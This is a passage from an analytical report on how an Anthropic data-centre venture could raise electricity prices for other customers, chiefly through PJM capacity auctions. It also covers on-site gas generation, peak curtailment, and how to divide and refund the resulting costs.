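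Anthropic could easily afford $120 million now, since its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its ability to pay over 20 years is less certain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's large fixed commitments with customers who can leave at any time. If Anthropic gave up a site because demand for its models had fallen, it would owe the exit payment just when it had less money.

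Some of Anthropic's other contracts contain terms that would reduce the risk. According to Global Data Center Hub, the prospectus describes certain power and data-centre arrangements with initial terms of 20 years, which would cover the whole repayment period in the example. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another data-centre operator's contract to buy power. If Anthropic gave a similar guarantee to the utility at each Theseus site, the utility could collect from Anthropic even if Theseus held the account. The partners announced no such guarantee in August.

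## How data-centre demand raises electricity prices, and by how much

Even if Anthropic paid for every line and substation that a Theseus site needed, the site would still compete with households for a limited supply of power and so raise its price. This increase does not appear on any invoice, but estimates for the PJM region put it at several times the cost of connecting data centres to the grid.

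### One price for every buyer

Some power plants cost far more to run than others, and the most expensive plant that the grid operator accepts sets the price for all of them. A new data centre's effect on the price therefore depends on which plant the operator would accept next. The table shows the plants in an invented region.

| Type of plant | Available power | Offer per megawatt-hour | Running total |
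|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 20,000 MW | $0 | 20,000 MW |
| Nuclear | 30,000 MW | $10 | 50,000 MW |
| Efficient gas | 45,000 MW | $30 | 95,000 MW |
| Older gas | 8,000 MW | $60 | 103,000 MW |
| Oil | 3,000 MW | $200 | 106,000 MW |

On a mild afternoon, customers use 80,000 megawatts and efficient gas plants set the price at $30. A data centre that draws another 1,000 megawatts does not change the price, so other customers don't pay more.

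On a hot evening the same customers use 94,500 megawatts. The data centre now pushes demand past 95,000, so the operator has to call on an older gas plant, and the price doubles to $60 for everyone. For that hour, the other customers together pay about $2.8 million more, while the data centre pays $60,000 for its own power.

A real market has hundreds of plants, and the price usually climbs in smaller steps. But the steps get larger as demand approaches the most the region can generate. A data centre can therefore leave prices almost unchanged in a region with plenty of spare capacity but raise them a lot in a region that is running short.

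Operators pay every plant the same price, so a nuclear plant willing to run for $10 receives $60. The usual defence against the charge of waste is that if operators paid each plant its own offer, owners would stop offering power at cost and try to guess the highest price they could get. Plants that are cheap to run also need the extra income to pay for their construction. In theory, high prices attract new plants, which bring prices down again. But a large plant takes years to build, and until it opens the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

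### Paying plants to be available

A plant that runs for only a few dozen hours a year may not earn enough from selling energy to stay open. PJM therefore also holds capacity auctions, in which it pays owners to have their plants ready in a future year (June to May), whether or not it needs them. It normally holds each auction about three years ahead, but recently only about two.

PJM forecasts the year's highest demand and adds a reserve, currently 20 per cent, which should limit shortages to about one day in ten years. Plant owners offer their capacity, and PJM credits each plant only with the output PJM can rely on when the system is at greatest risk. The less capacity PJM can find relative to its requirement, the more it is willing to pay for each megawatt. Every accepted plant receives the same price, unless weak power lines force one part of the region to depend on more expensive local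 plants.

PJM states the price in dollars per megawatt-day. At the latest price of $325, a plant credited with 500 megawatts earns about $59 million a year for being available. Utilities and retail suppliers pay according to how much their customers use at the busiest times, and pass the cost on to them.

Suppose a region buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $250 per megawatt-day. A 1,000-megawatt data centre arrives and the price rises to $260. The cost to everyone else is:

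*extra yearly cost = capacity the other users need × rise in price × 365 days*

That comes to 100,000 × $10 × 365, or $365 million a year. The data centre's own capacity bill is 1,000 × $260 × 365, or about $95 million, excluding the reserve it would also need.

The data centre pays in full for the capacity it uses, at the same price as everyone else, but other users are still $365 million a year worse off. To offset that, the data centre's owner or tenant would have to pay $460 million a year in total, nearly five times the data centre's capacity bill.

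Other regions pay for capacity differently. Most of Texas has no capacity auction, so generators there have to earn all their revenue from energy prices, which can jump when supply is short. In states such as Georgia, customers pay for the utility's own plants through regulated rates, so there is no auction price for a data centre to raise.

### What PJM's auctions have cost

PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold in a single auction, from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It has stayed above $300 since then, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

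Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, has estimated how much of the cost is due to data centres by recalculating each auction without the expected demand from existing and forecast data centres. The trade publications RTO Insider and Utility Dive reported its results for the first and latest of the four auctions it has analysed, and Energy Central's *Data centers ‘primary reason’ for high PJM capacity prices* reported those for the second.

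| Year beginning June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Part due to data centres | Total without data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

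The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the four auctions' $63.6 billion total, or 46 per cent, to data centres. They were not the only cause of the increase. By the monitor's figures in the last column, capacity for the year beginning June 2028 would have cost more than four times as much as it did four years earlier even without data centres.

The part due to data centres has fallen in each auction, although their expected demand has grown. The main reason is a price cap, which PJM introduced after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. All three auctions since then have ended at the cap, so additional data centres could not raise the price further. PJM calculated that without the cap the latest price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost $29.7 billion, about $13 billion more than the actual figure. It cautioned that power-plant owners might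 have made different offers without it.

The cap spares customers part of the price increase but does not supply the missing power. In the latest auction, PJM (2026) bought 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires. PJM does not think the shortfall will necessarily cause blackouts, but it will have to run the system with smaller reserves, which increases customers' risk of shortages.

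The cap also makes it harder to estimate a single site's effect. Removing 1,000 megawatts from the latest forecast would probably have left the price at the $325 cap, because the uncapped price was far higher. An expert could therefore conclude that one Theseus site had no effect on the capacity price. As with regional power lines, every other developer could make the same argument, although together the sites added $6.3 billion.

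### How far the monitor's estimates can be trusted

The monitor's figures measure the increase in all capacity payments, including those data centres make. For the example 1,000-megawatt data centre, the same method would give $460 million, of which other users pay $365 million. The $29.4 billion is therefore more than households and other businesses will pay because of data centres, though it is hard to say by how much. That depends partly on how many of the forecast data centres open and start paying.

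The auction totals also overstate what customers pay at auction prices. PJM points out that some utilities supply their own capacity or have bought it under long-term contracts, so the auction price does not affect that part of their costs.

The monitor's estimates cover only capacity costs. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, says data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs in the region. Nobody has published a comparable total for all three.

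A different objection is that data centres only brought the price increase forward. Brent Nelson of the energy consultancy Ascend Analytics argues in *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis* that other growth in demand would eventually have caused the same increase. In the long run, the capacity price has to be high enough to pay for new plants, whoever needs them.

Nelson's argument is reasonable for the long run, but the timing of a price increase matters a great deal to customers. If data centres bring a $5 billion annual increase forward by six years, customers pay an extra $30 billion.

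The high prices have also brought in little new supply so far. New and expanded plants added only 525 megawatts in the latest auction, less than a tenth of the shortfall. New Jersey's utility regulator gives two reasons in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026): investors do not know how many data centres will be built, and PJM is considering major market changes that could alter what a new plant would earn.

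### Paying now for data centres that may never open

A capacity auction buys power for forecast demand, so data centres can raise the price years before they open. In the auction for the year beginning June 2025, including forecast data centres raised the total cost by 115 per cent, according to the monitor's analysis quoted by RTO Insider.

This demand is hard to forecast because a developer may ask several utilities for a connection while intending to build only one data centre, and other projects fail to get local permission or financing. If PJM buys capacity for a site that never opens, customers still pay for it, because the auction has already fixed the price. In its annual review of 2025, quoted by Utility Dive, the monitor called the effect on customers "irreversible" for the years already covered by PJM's auctions.

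PJM's next auction, for the year beginning June 2029, is due on 9 December 2026. In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's electricity customers, asked PJM's board in August to prevent excessive prices. It noted that PJM was introducing stricter checks on data-centre forecasts but would not normally complete the new forecast until February, after the auction, and that developers were finding it harder to get local approval. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reported that by November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor were asking PJM to postpone the auction.

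After PJM's board refused, advocates from Maryland and four other states asked FERC to order a separate auction for data-centre demand. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) sets out PJM's reasons for going ahead. PJM argued that uncertainty about data centres was no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts, and that the price cap protected customers. Its board chair warned that a late postponement would disrupt the market and that leaving out data centres could make the supply less reliable.

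PJM is right that every forecast can be wrong, but the number of homes in a region rarely changes much in two years, while one cancelled data-centre campus can remove 1,000 megawatts from the forecast. PJM's warning about reliability is stronger, because if it left the data centres out and they opened anyway, the region would be even shorter of power unless a separate auction had found supplies for them.

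A Theseus site in PJM would probably affect capacity prices mainly from June 2029 onwards, because PJM had already held its main auctions for all earlier years when Anthropic announced the venture in August 2026. Some of the effect could have started sooner if a local utility had already included the site in its forecast under another developer's name. The site would affect energy prices only once its servers were running.

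### From the wholesale market to a household bill

In the first seven months of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour, including energy, capacity and transmission. That was 46 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, although customers used only about 2 per cent more electricity. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $10.48 of the $116.53 to data centres' effect on the capacity market, which is more than half of the capacity cost.

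For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, $10.48 per megawatt-hour comes to about $9.40 a month. This is a rough guide, because suppliers buy some power in advance and utilities divide capacity costs among their customers in different ways. Utility Dive (2026) noted that the figure excludes any effect of data centres on energy or transmission prices.

Capacity is only part of a household's electricity bill, so a large rise in its price raises the total by a much smaller percentage. When the capacity price rose 22 per cent, from $269.92 to $329.17, PJM expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5 to 5 per cent, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*. The much larger jump a year earlier would have raised bills proportionately more. An energy-company executive quoted by Utility Dive expected the monthly capacity charge for a factory or other business that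 needs 10 megawatts to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028.

Of the $36.96 rise in the cost of a megawatt-hour in 2026, about $24 came from energy prices and $11 from capacity. Data centres probably account for some of the energy increase, but the monitor's breakdown for January to June shows two larger causes.

The first was a rule that lets PJM add a penalty to the local power price when a power line reaches its limit and no available plant can relieve it. The penalty is normally based on $2,000 per megawatt-hour. These penalties accounted for 45 per cent of the rise in energy prices. On the highest-voltage lines affected, most of the penalties came during a January winter storm. The monitor blamed PJM as well as the weather, because operators often triggered the penalty by setting a line's limit about 5 per cent below its normal rating.

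Fuel was the second cause, at 35 per cent of the increase, mainly because gas plants cost more to run. Data centres do not cause winter storms or higher gas prices, but these factors can interact with data-centre demand, because a line that already carries power to a cluster of data centres has less spare capacity in cold weather. In May, penalties also applied for several hours to lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster in northern Virginia.

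### Why other studies seem to disagree

In 2025 Bloomberg reported that wholesale electricity near data centres cost up to 267 per cent more than it had five years earlier. An increase of that size would raise a price of $30 per megawatt-hour to about $110. For a household paying 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, including 3 cents for wholesale energy, the same increase would add 8 cents, or 53 per cent, if it lasted all year and the supplier had bought no power in advance.

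The 267 per cent figure describes only the most extreme cases. The rise also looks larger because it is measured from 2020, when low demand during the pandemic and cheap gas kept wholesale prices unusually low. Bloomberg's comparison shows that prices rose sharply near data centres, but it cannot show how much they would have risen without the data centres.

Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared the retail prices customers pay across American states and found that prices often rose less where demand grew. This is probably because utilities had spare capacity and could spread the fixed cost of their grids and power plants over more sales.

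A comparison of states cannot prove that growth in demand held prices down. Companies that use a lot of electricity prefer to build where it is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so low prices may attract data centres. The average price across all customers can also fall without any household paying less. If households use 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 15 cents and a group of data centres adds 5 billion at 7 cents, the state's average price drops to about 12.3 cents, but households still pay 15 cents.

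The dates explain much of the conflict with the evidence from PJM. The Berkeley and Brattle comparison covered the years up to 2024, when PJM capacity was still cheap. Customers began paying the first of the high auction prices in June 2025, so the comparison could not have captured the resulting increase in bills.

In 2025 ICF, a consultancy, projected that residential electricity rates would rise by 15 to 40 per cent by 2030, depending on the region, or roughly 3 to 7 per cent a year. The projection covers every cause of higher rates, including new power lines and plants to meet growing demand of all kinds, so it does not isolate the effect of data centres. It also depends on how many data centres open and how quickly companies can build power plants to supply them.

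All of these results could be true of the same utility at different times. Suppose a utility has spare plants and half-empty lines in 2020. New data centres share the fixed costs, and household rates rise more slowly than in neighbouring states. By 2025 the spare capacity is gone, and wholesale prices jump on the hottest and coldest days. The utility then builds new plants and lines, and by 2030 its customers are paying for them. The same data centre would have helped to hold rates down if it had opened in 2020, but to raise them if it had opened in 2026.

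For Theseus, the most recent evidence from regions short of power is a better guide than a national average from the years of surplus, but it applies mainly to PJM and markets with similar shortages. If Theseus built in a state whose utility had plenty of spare capacity, other customers might face little or no price increase, and Anthropic would owe little or nothing.

### Separating data centres from the other causes

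American electricity bills were rising before the AI boom. Utilities have been replacing old poles and wires, repairing storm damage and, in the western states, protecting lines against wildfires. Gas prices affect both what utilities pay for fuel and the market price of power. In PJM, old coal plants have been closing while the equipment for new plants remains hard to get. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's capacity shortage to global supply-chain problems as well as the surge in data-centre demand.

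Some critics put more of the blame on PJM itself. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and how far it can rely on each type of plant. In *Full of Cold Air*, they estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they regard PJM's auction design as the main reason for higher bills in the region. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on power and data centres to the industry, and share the details of their method only with subscribers.

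PJM changed two important rules in its auction for the year beginning June 2025, just as prices began to rise sharply. It introduced a stricter way of crediting plants for their reliability, and it included demand from the main utility zone in Virginia, which had previously arranged its capacity separately. Both changes affected the balance of supply and demand, so the ninefold price rise cannot be attributed to data centres alone.

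But a modelling error and a data-centre boom can both cause the same increase. Suppose capacity costs $300 per megawatt-day when both are present, $150 without the data centres, $200 without the error, and $130 without either. Removing the data centres saves $150 and removing the error saves $100, for a total of $250. But removing both saves only $170, because each adds more to the price when the other is present.

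The monitor's $29.4 billion and SemiAnalysis's $12 billion estimate may overlap in this way, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. The same problem would arise in deciding what Anthropic owed. In the invented example, if Anthropic's site were the only data centre, one calculation would attribute $150 of the $300 price to it. But an expert who first corrected PJM's error would compare $200 with $130 and put the increase at $70.

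## Adding supply, cutting peak use and repaying the remaining increase

Anthropic can prevent part of a price increase by adding generation and cutting its data centres' power use at peak times. The amount left to "estimate and cover", as it put it in February, depends on how well these two measures work. In the earlier capacity example, a 1,000-megawatt data centre cost other users $365 million a year.

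### Power that would not otherwise exist

A power source is additional if it would not exist without the buyer's money. An additional plant whose dependable output matches a data centre's demand roughly cancels the data centre's effect on the price, because it adds as much supply as the data centre adds demand. If the plant would have been running anyway, only the demand is new, and the price rises as much as if the buyer had not paid for the plant.

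Suppose a developer has land and permits for a gas plant, but banks will not lend until somebody agrees to buy the power. Anthropic signs a long contract, and the plant opens on the same day as the data centre. PJM credits the plant with 600 megawatts of dependable output. The region then has to find another 400 megawatts instead of 1,000. If the capacity price moves in proportion, it rises by $4 per megawatt-day instead of $10:

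*remaining yearly cost = 100,000 megawatts × $4 × 365 days = $146 million*

If Anthropic instead contracts for the whole output of a 1,000-megawatt nuclear reactor that has been running for 30 years, it can truthfully report that it has bought as much power as it uses. But the region has 1,000 megawatts more demand and no new plants, so other users still pay $365 million. *Making the Most of Data Centers* (2025), from the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, objects to such contracts because they can take reliable plants away from the grid without adding anything new. The contract would add supply only if the reactor would otherwise have closed, or if Anthropic paid to increase the reactor's output.

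A new plant can also open late. If the 600-megawatt gas plant opens three years after the data centre, other users pay the full $365 million in each of those three years and $146 million a year afterwards.

| Source of power | Dependable new supply | Yearly cost to other users | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plant, on time | 600 MW | $146 million | $1.46 billion |
| Existing nuclear plant | None | $365 million | $3.65 billion |
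| New gas plant, three years late | None for three years, then 600 MW | $365 million for three years, then $146 million | $2.12 billion |

The late plant is probably the most realistic of the three. Data centres take 18 to 24 months to build, but new fossil-fuel plants take many years, according to *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The research firm BloombergNEF found that bringing gas power online in the United States took 23 per cent longer in 2025 than in 2023 (Marshall 2026, *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*).

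The $146 million figure is right only if the price moves in proportion to the shortage, which it may not do. In the earlier example of a hot evening, the new data centre pushed demand 500 megawatts past the point where the energy price doubled. A new 400-megawatt plant would have left the region 100 megawatts short and the price would still have doubled, while a 500-megawatt plant would have prevented the whole increase.

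How Anthropic measures the match between its plants and its demand also matters. A solar farm might average a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so Anthropic would need 4,000 megawatts of panels to produce as much energy as the data centre uses. But PJM can't rely on solar panels on a winter evening, and might credit the farm with only a tenth of its maximum output, or 400 megawatts. Anthropic would then have matched its annual consumption but left the region 600 megawatts short, which would cost other users $219 million a year. The panels would offset some of that cost by reducing energy prices on sunny days. In *A Better Path to Managing Data Center Load Growth*, NRDC recommends a stricter test, under which data centres would match their demand with clean energy hour by hour.

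Even a new plant may not add to the supply that would have existed without Anthropic. High capacity prices are supposed to attract new plants, so a developer who signs with Anthropic might have built anyway a year or two later. Manufacturers can also make only a limited number of turbines each year, so if Anthropic takes one that a utility would have bought, the utility's customers wait longer for a new plant.

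### Gas generators at the data centre

A data centre can avoid the grid by making its own electricity. Engineers call this generation "behind the meter" because it is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. A site that never connects to the grid needs no substation from the utility and adds nothing to demand in PJM's auctions, so it spares other users the full $365 million in the example.

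Developers choose on-site gas mainly because a grid connection can take years. The research firm Cleanview estimated in October 2026 that 110 gigawatts of on-site gas projects were under way, more than five times its earlier count, according to Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*.

On-site generators help the grid less if the site keeps a grid connection as backup. Generators break down, and the rapid swings in power use from AI work put extra strain on them. Latitude Media describes cracked turbines at the Colossus campus in Memphis, and a data centre in Loudoun County that lost its on-site gas plant and ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. If a 1,000-megawatt site relied on the grid during breakdowns, the utility would have to build lines, and PJM would have to buy capacity, for the full 1,000 megawatts. Other users could then face much the same cost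 as if the site had no generators. They would avoid that cost only if the utility had the right to refuse backup power when supply was short.

On-site generation also moves some of the competition for power into the gas market. In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors to expect "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity" (quoted in Hong, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, 2026). *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), from the trade publication Marcellus Drilling News, concluded from the same filing that the company worries less about finding gas than about getting it through the pipelines.

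A single site would hardly affect the national gas price, because one gigawatt of simple generators running all day burns roughly 0.2 per cent of American gas production. But all 110 gigawatts, running constantly, would burn between a sixth and a quarter of that production, depending on the generators' efficiency.

If gas prices rose, households would pay more for gas heating and also for electricity, because gas plants often set its market price. A modern gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each megawatt-hour. A 10-cent increase in the gas price per million Btu would raise the plant's costs by 70 cents per megawatt-hour. In a region that uses 80,000 megawatts on average and where gas always sets the price, customers would pay about $490 million more a year.

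The August promise covers electricity price increases, so it doesn't cover higher heating bills. As worded, it would cover electricity price increases caused by a Theseus site's gas use, but it would be hard to separate that site's effect from everything else that moves gas prices. The Information notes that American exporters plan to more than double their capacity to liquefy gas by 2029, so foreign buyers may bid up American gas prices, although producers can respond by drilling more.

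Pipelines raise the same cost-sharing question as power lines. According to a commentary in Utility Dive, regulators handle gas and electricity in separate proceedings, so no single proceeding shows customers the whole cost. Discussions of large-load tariffs almost never cover the pipelines and gas storage that new power plants need.

The demand for generators also affects other buyers. BloombergNEF estimated that the cost of building a gas plant rose 66 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A plant that would have cost a utility $1.5 billion would now cost about $2.5 billion, and its customers would repay the difference, with a return, over decades. Data centres are only one cause. In its prospectus, Anthropic also attributes the high price of electrical equipment to tariffs and limited factory capacity. No expert could determine how much of the extra $1 billion was due to one Theseus site, so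 the utility's customers will almost certainly bear this cost.

### Anthropic's generators and who pays for the fuel

In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, the largest known purchase of its kind by an AI company. The seller was OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but instead took over the orders and the work needed to install the generators. It expects to receive them within two years.

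The newspaper relied on one anonymous source, and both companies declined to comment. The investment bank that advised OnePWR has separately listed a $3.4 billion sale of the company's power-generation business to an unnamed AI laboratory, and the matching price makes the report credible. The price is equivalent to $2,000 per kilowatt, including the means of installation.

Nobody has said where Anthropic will use the generators, so they may have nothing to do with Theseus. If they did go to a Theseus site, they would pass only part of the additionality test. Caterpillar already had the orders, and if OnePWR had failed to pay, another buyer would probably have taken the machines, so Anthropic's money may mainly have affected who gets them. But 1.7 gigawatts of generators would keep a large campus off the grid, and its neighbours would benefit from that even if another buyer would otherwise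 have taken the generators.

EconoTimes found no link in the filing between the OnePWR purchase and the contracts under which Anthropic will pay for fuel at some of its planned sites. Global Data Center Hub reports that the contracts put no limit on the fuel costs a developer can pass to Anthropic. This protects the developer and its lenders, who might otherwise refuse to finance a gas plant that has to run for 20 years at unknown fuel prices. It also keeps the fuel costs off the bills of a utility's customers, but it does not help customers elsewhere who pay more because Anthropic is buying gas too.

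A site with both generators and a grid connection will choose the cheaper source in each hour. Suppose gas costs $4 per million Btu and the site's generators need 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour, compared with 7 million at a modern power plant. The site can generate a megawatt-hour for $40 in fuel or buy it for $28 when a modern plant sets the market price. It would buy on mild days, when its demand hardly affects the price, and run its own generators when the market price rose above $40. That pattern would suit other customers well, provided the generators worked on the days when prices were high.

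*How AI is powered* (2026), by the Better Data Center Project, estimates where all of Anthropic's American electricity will come from in 2028. It found specific locations for between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts of the 15 gigawatts of computing that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026. On-site gas will power about 2.5 gigawatts of the capacity it located, and 80 per cent of that gas power will come from simple turbines and engines that burn more fuel than modern plants. For grid power, it counts the plants that would run more because of Anthropic's demand. These mostly burn gas and coal, because wind, solar and nuclear plants already run as much as they can. The paper estimates that gas will supply 87 per cent of Anthropic's power and coal 11 per cent.

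This method is right for the first few years and follows the same logic as an estimate of the price effect. It becomes less reliable later, because lasting demand leads developers to build new plants, including solar or wind farms. The estimate also includes data centres that Anthropic only rents, so it does not describe Theseus.

By November, Anthropic had disclosed no contract for new renewable power in the United States. Its only known deals were in Norway and Canada, too far away to lower prices in Pennsylvania. Its prospectus warned that clean power might not be available in the amounts or on the schedule it needs. If Anthropic draws about 7 gigawatts from the grid without matching new supply, its commitment to "estimate and cover" price increases will matter more than its aim of adding generation.

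### Cutting use in the busiest hours

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time they have plants and lines to spare. A data centre that stopped drawing power during peak hours could use this spare capacity the rest of the time without requiring utilities to build more. In the hot-evening example, cutting the site's demand from 1,000 megawatts to 500 would have stopped the price from doubling.

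Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) how much new demand the country's grid could take if that demand were cut at peak times. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas with about 95 per cent of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new load to every hour and reduced it whenever the total would have passed the area's previous summer or winter peak.

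| Share of yearly energy use that new customers give up | New demand the grids could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25 per cent | 76 gigawatts |
| 0.5 per cent | 98 gigawatts |
| 1 per cent | 126 gigawatts |

Cutting a year's electricity use by 0.25 per cent is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours. In the study, most cuts were partial, spread over about 85 hours a year and lasting less than two hours each on average. PJM could add the most new demand of any area, 18 gigawatts, if new customers cut their annual use by 0.5 per cent.

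The researchers assumed that each grid could safely meet its old peak again, and they did not model congested power lines or limits on how quickly plants can change their output. They warned that their results did not mean the country could do without new plants and lines. Their first assumption is doubtful in PJM, which has failed to buy all the capacity that its reliability standard requires. They also calculated how much demand a grid could serve, but did not estimate prices. A site that shuts down for 22 hours a year still buys energy in the other 8,738 hours, including some when energy is expensive.

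Later work has tested whether data centres can make such cuts. In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI and its partners reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 per cent for three hours during peak demand by slowing or postponing less urgent jobs. The trial showed that the method works on a small scale, but a gigawatt campus has thousands of times as many chips, and some customers would not accept slower responses. In *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025), Knittel, Senga and Wang modelled Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the western states and found that data centres able to shift work to other times lowered the total cost of supplying power in all three regions.

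At the price Anthropic reportedly pays for computing at Colossus, a megawatt of computing costs it up to about $5,700 an hour, far more than the electricity costs even in a shortage. Shutting down a 1,000-megawatt site for 22 hours would therefore waste up to about $125 million of computing, though the true cost would probably be lower because the site could postpone some jobs and run others on batteries. Anthropic would not do this to save on its own electricity bill. But if it owed other electricity users $365 million a year and could avoid most of that by shutting down, doing so would save it money. A promise that Anthropic had to honour in full would therefore give it a strong reason to use the curtailment systems it says it is developing.

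PJM would have to know about the cut in advance. If it forecast 1,000 megawatts of demand and bought capacity for all of it, customers would pay the higher price even if the data centre switched off on every hot day. If Anthropic made a binding agreement to draw no more than 400 megawatts in a shortage, PJM could leave the other 600 out of its forecast. This would affect the capacity price as much as the new 600-megawatt plant would, and Anthropic would owe $146 million. It could use the agreement in the years before the plant opened.

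NRDC would make such an arrangement compulsory. Under its proposal, a new data centre in PJM would receive power only when there was enough to spare, until it added supply or storage, or cut its demand. The group estimates that this would save about $100 billion through 2032. States are exploring a similar idea called "Bring Your Own Generation", according to a commentary from Duke University.

### Estimating the price without the data centre

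To calculate the remaining increase, an expert has to estimate what consumers would have paid if the data centre had not been built. They could recalculate PJM's auctions without one Theseus site, as the market monitor has done for all data centres together, and then do a similar calculation for each hour in the energy market.

The calculation should include any savings. A data centre can lower other customers' bills where a utility has spare capacity, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills 2026* (2026). Suppose a site raises capacity costs across a region by $365 million but reduces delivery charges for the local utility's customers by $50 million. If Anthropic repaid only the difference of $315 million, customers of other utilities would get back less than they lost, because the savings went to only a small share of the people who paid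 the $365 million. An expert would need to compare costs and savings separately for each utility's customers.

It's also hard to say what would have happened without Theseus. Another developer might have built a data centre on the same land and drawn the same power. An expert who assumed this would conclude that Theseus had no effect on prices, and the other developer's expert could use the same argument. For the promise to mean anything, the expert has to estimate what prices would have been without that demand from either developer.

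The choice of period can change the total even more than the choice of method. If the higher price leads investors to build plants they would not otherwise have built, the increase may fade after a few years. At $365 million a year, an increase lasting five years costs other users about $1.8 billion, and one lasting 20 years costs them $7.3 billion. An expert would need to update the estimate regularly, because nobody can know in the first year how quickly new plants will be built.

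The expert also has to choose a region, because an estimate limited to the local utility's customers could miss most of the cost. The expert would naturally estimate capacity market costs across PJM's whole territory, with adjustments where weak power lines produce a separate local price. The estimate for local substations and power lines would cover the area served by the utility that built them.

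### Dividing the increase among several data centres

A region short of power is likely to have many new data centres, and each can raise the capacity price by more than the last as power gets scarcer. Suppose three identical 1,000-megawatt sites open in the same year, one of them built by Theseus. The price rises from $250 to $255 with the first site, to $265 with the second and to $298 with the third. The other users need 100,000 megawatts, so the three sites together cost them $1.75 billion a year. Anthropic's share depends on whether the expert counts the Theseus site first, second or third.

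| When the expert counts the Theseus site | Rise in the price | What Anthropic owes each year |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5 | $183 million |
| Second | $10 | $365 million |
| Third | $33 | $1.2 billion |

If each of the three owners counted its own site first, together they would repay about $550 million, less than a third of what other users had lost. If each counted its own site last, they would repay $3.6 billion, twice the loss.

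On a hot evening all three sites draw the same amount of power at the same moment, and switching off any one of them would help equally. Counting the sites in order of their opening dates ignores this, though it may seem fair because the first used spare power and the last caused the shortage. It would also let an owner reduce its bill by opening a month before its competitors.

Economists' standard solution is the Shapley value. The expert calculates a site's effect for every order in which the sites could be added, then averages the results. With three identical sites, each owner owes a third of the total, or $584 million. The shares always add up to the whole increase, and a site that cuts its use in the busiest hours gets a smaller share because it adds less in every order.

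Using the Shapley value would also solve the problem of PJM's price cap. If a cap had stopped the price at $265, removing any one of the three sites would not have lowered it, even though the three together would have raised it by $15. The Shapley value assigns $5 of that increase to each site, and Anthropic would owe $183 million.

Anthropic could not do this calculation alone, because the calculation requires data on its competitors' demand. The market monitor has much of the necessary data and already calculates the combined effect. Anthropic would also have to accept a larger bill than it could defend if the calculation removed only its own site from a capped auction.

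All these methods count households' electricity use first and then add the data centres'. This order is appropriate here because Anthropic has already accepted that consumers should not pay for its demand. An economist might still object that a family's air conditioner raises the price on a hot evening just as a server does.

### Returning the money to customers

In the original example, the $365 million belongs to everyone who paid the higher capacity price, including shops and factories. If "consumers" means only households, and they use a third of the region's power, Anthropic owes them about $122 million. Some customers will have lost less than others because their utility owns power plants or bought capacity before the price rose, so equal payments would give them too much and the rest too little.

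The sum for each household would be small. If the region uses 60,000 megawatts on average, $365 million comes to about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 60 cents a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Sending cheques for that amount would be impractical, so the money would have to go through organisations that already have an account with each customer.

A bill credit is the most direct way to repay customers. Anthropic pays the utility, which takes a small amount off the price of each kilowatt-hour. Customers receive the money in the months when they pay the higher price, so it does not matter much if they later move. But a site in PJM affects customers of dozens of utilities and retail suppliers in thirteen states. Anthropic could instead pay PJM, which could divide the money among the utilities and suppliers in proportion to the capacity they buy. That would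 probably need federal approval, and a supplier whose customers have fixed-price contracts might keep its share.

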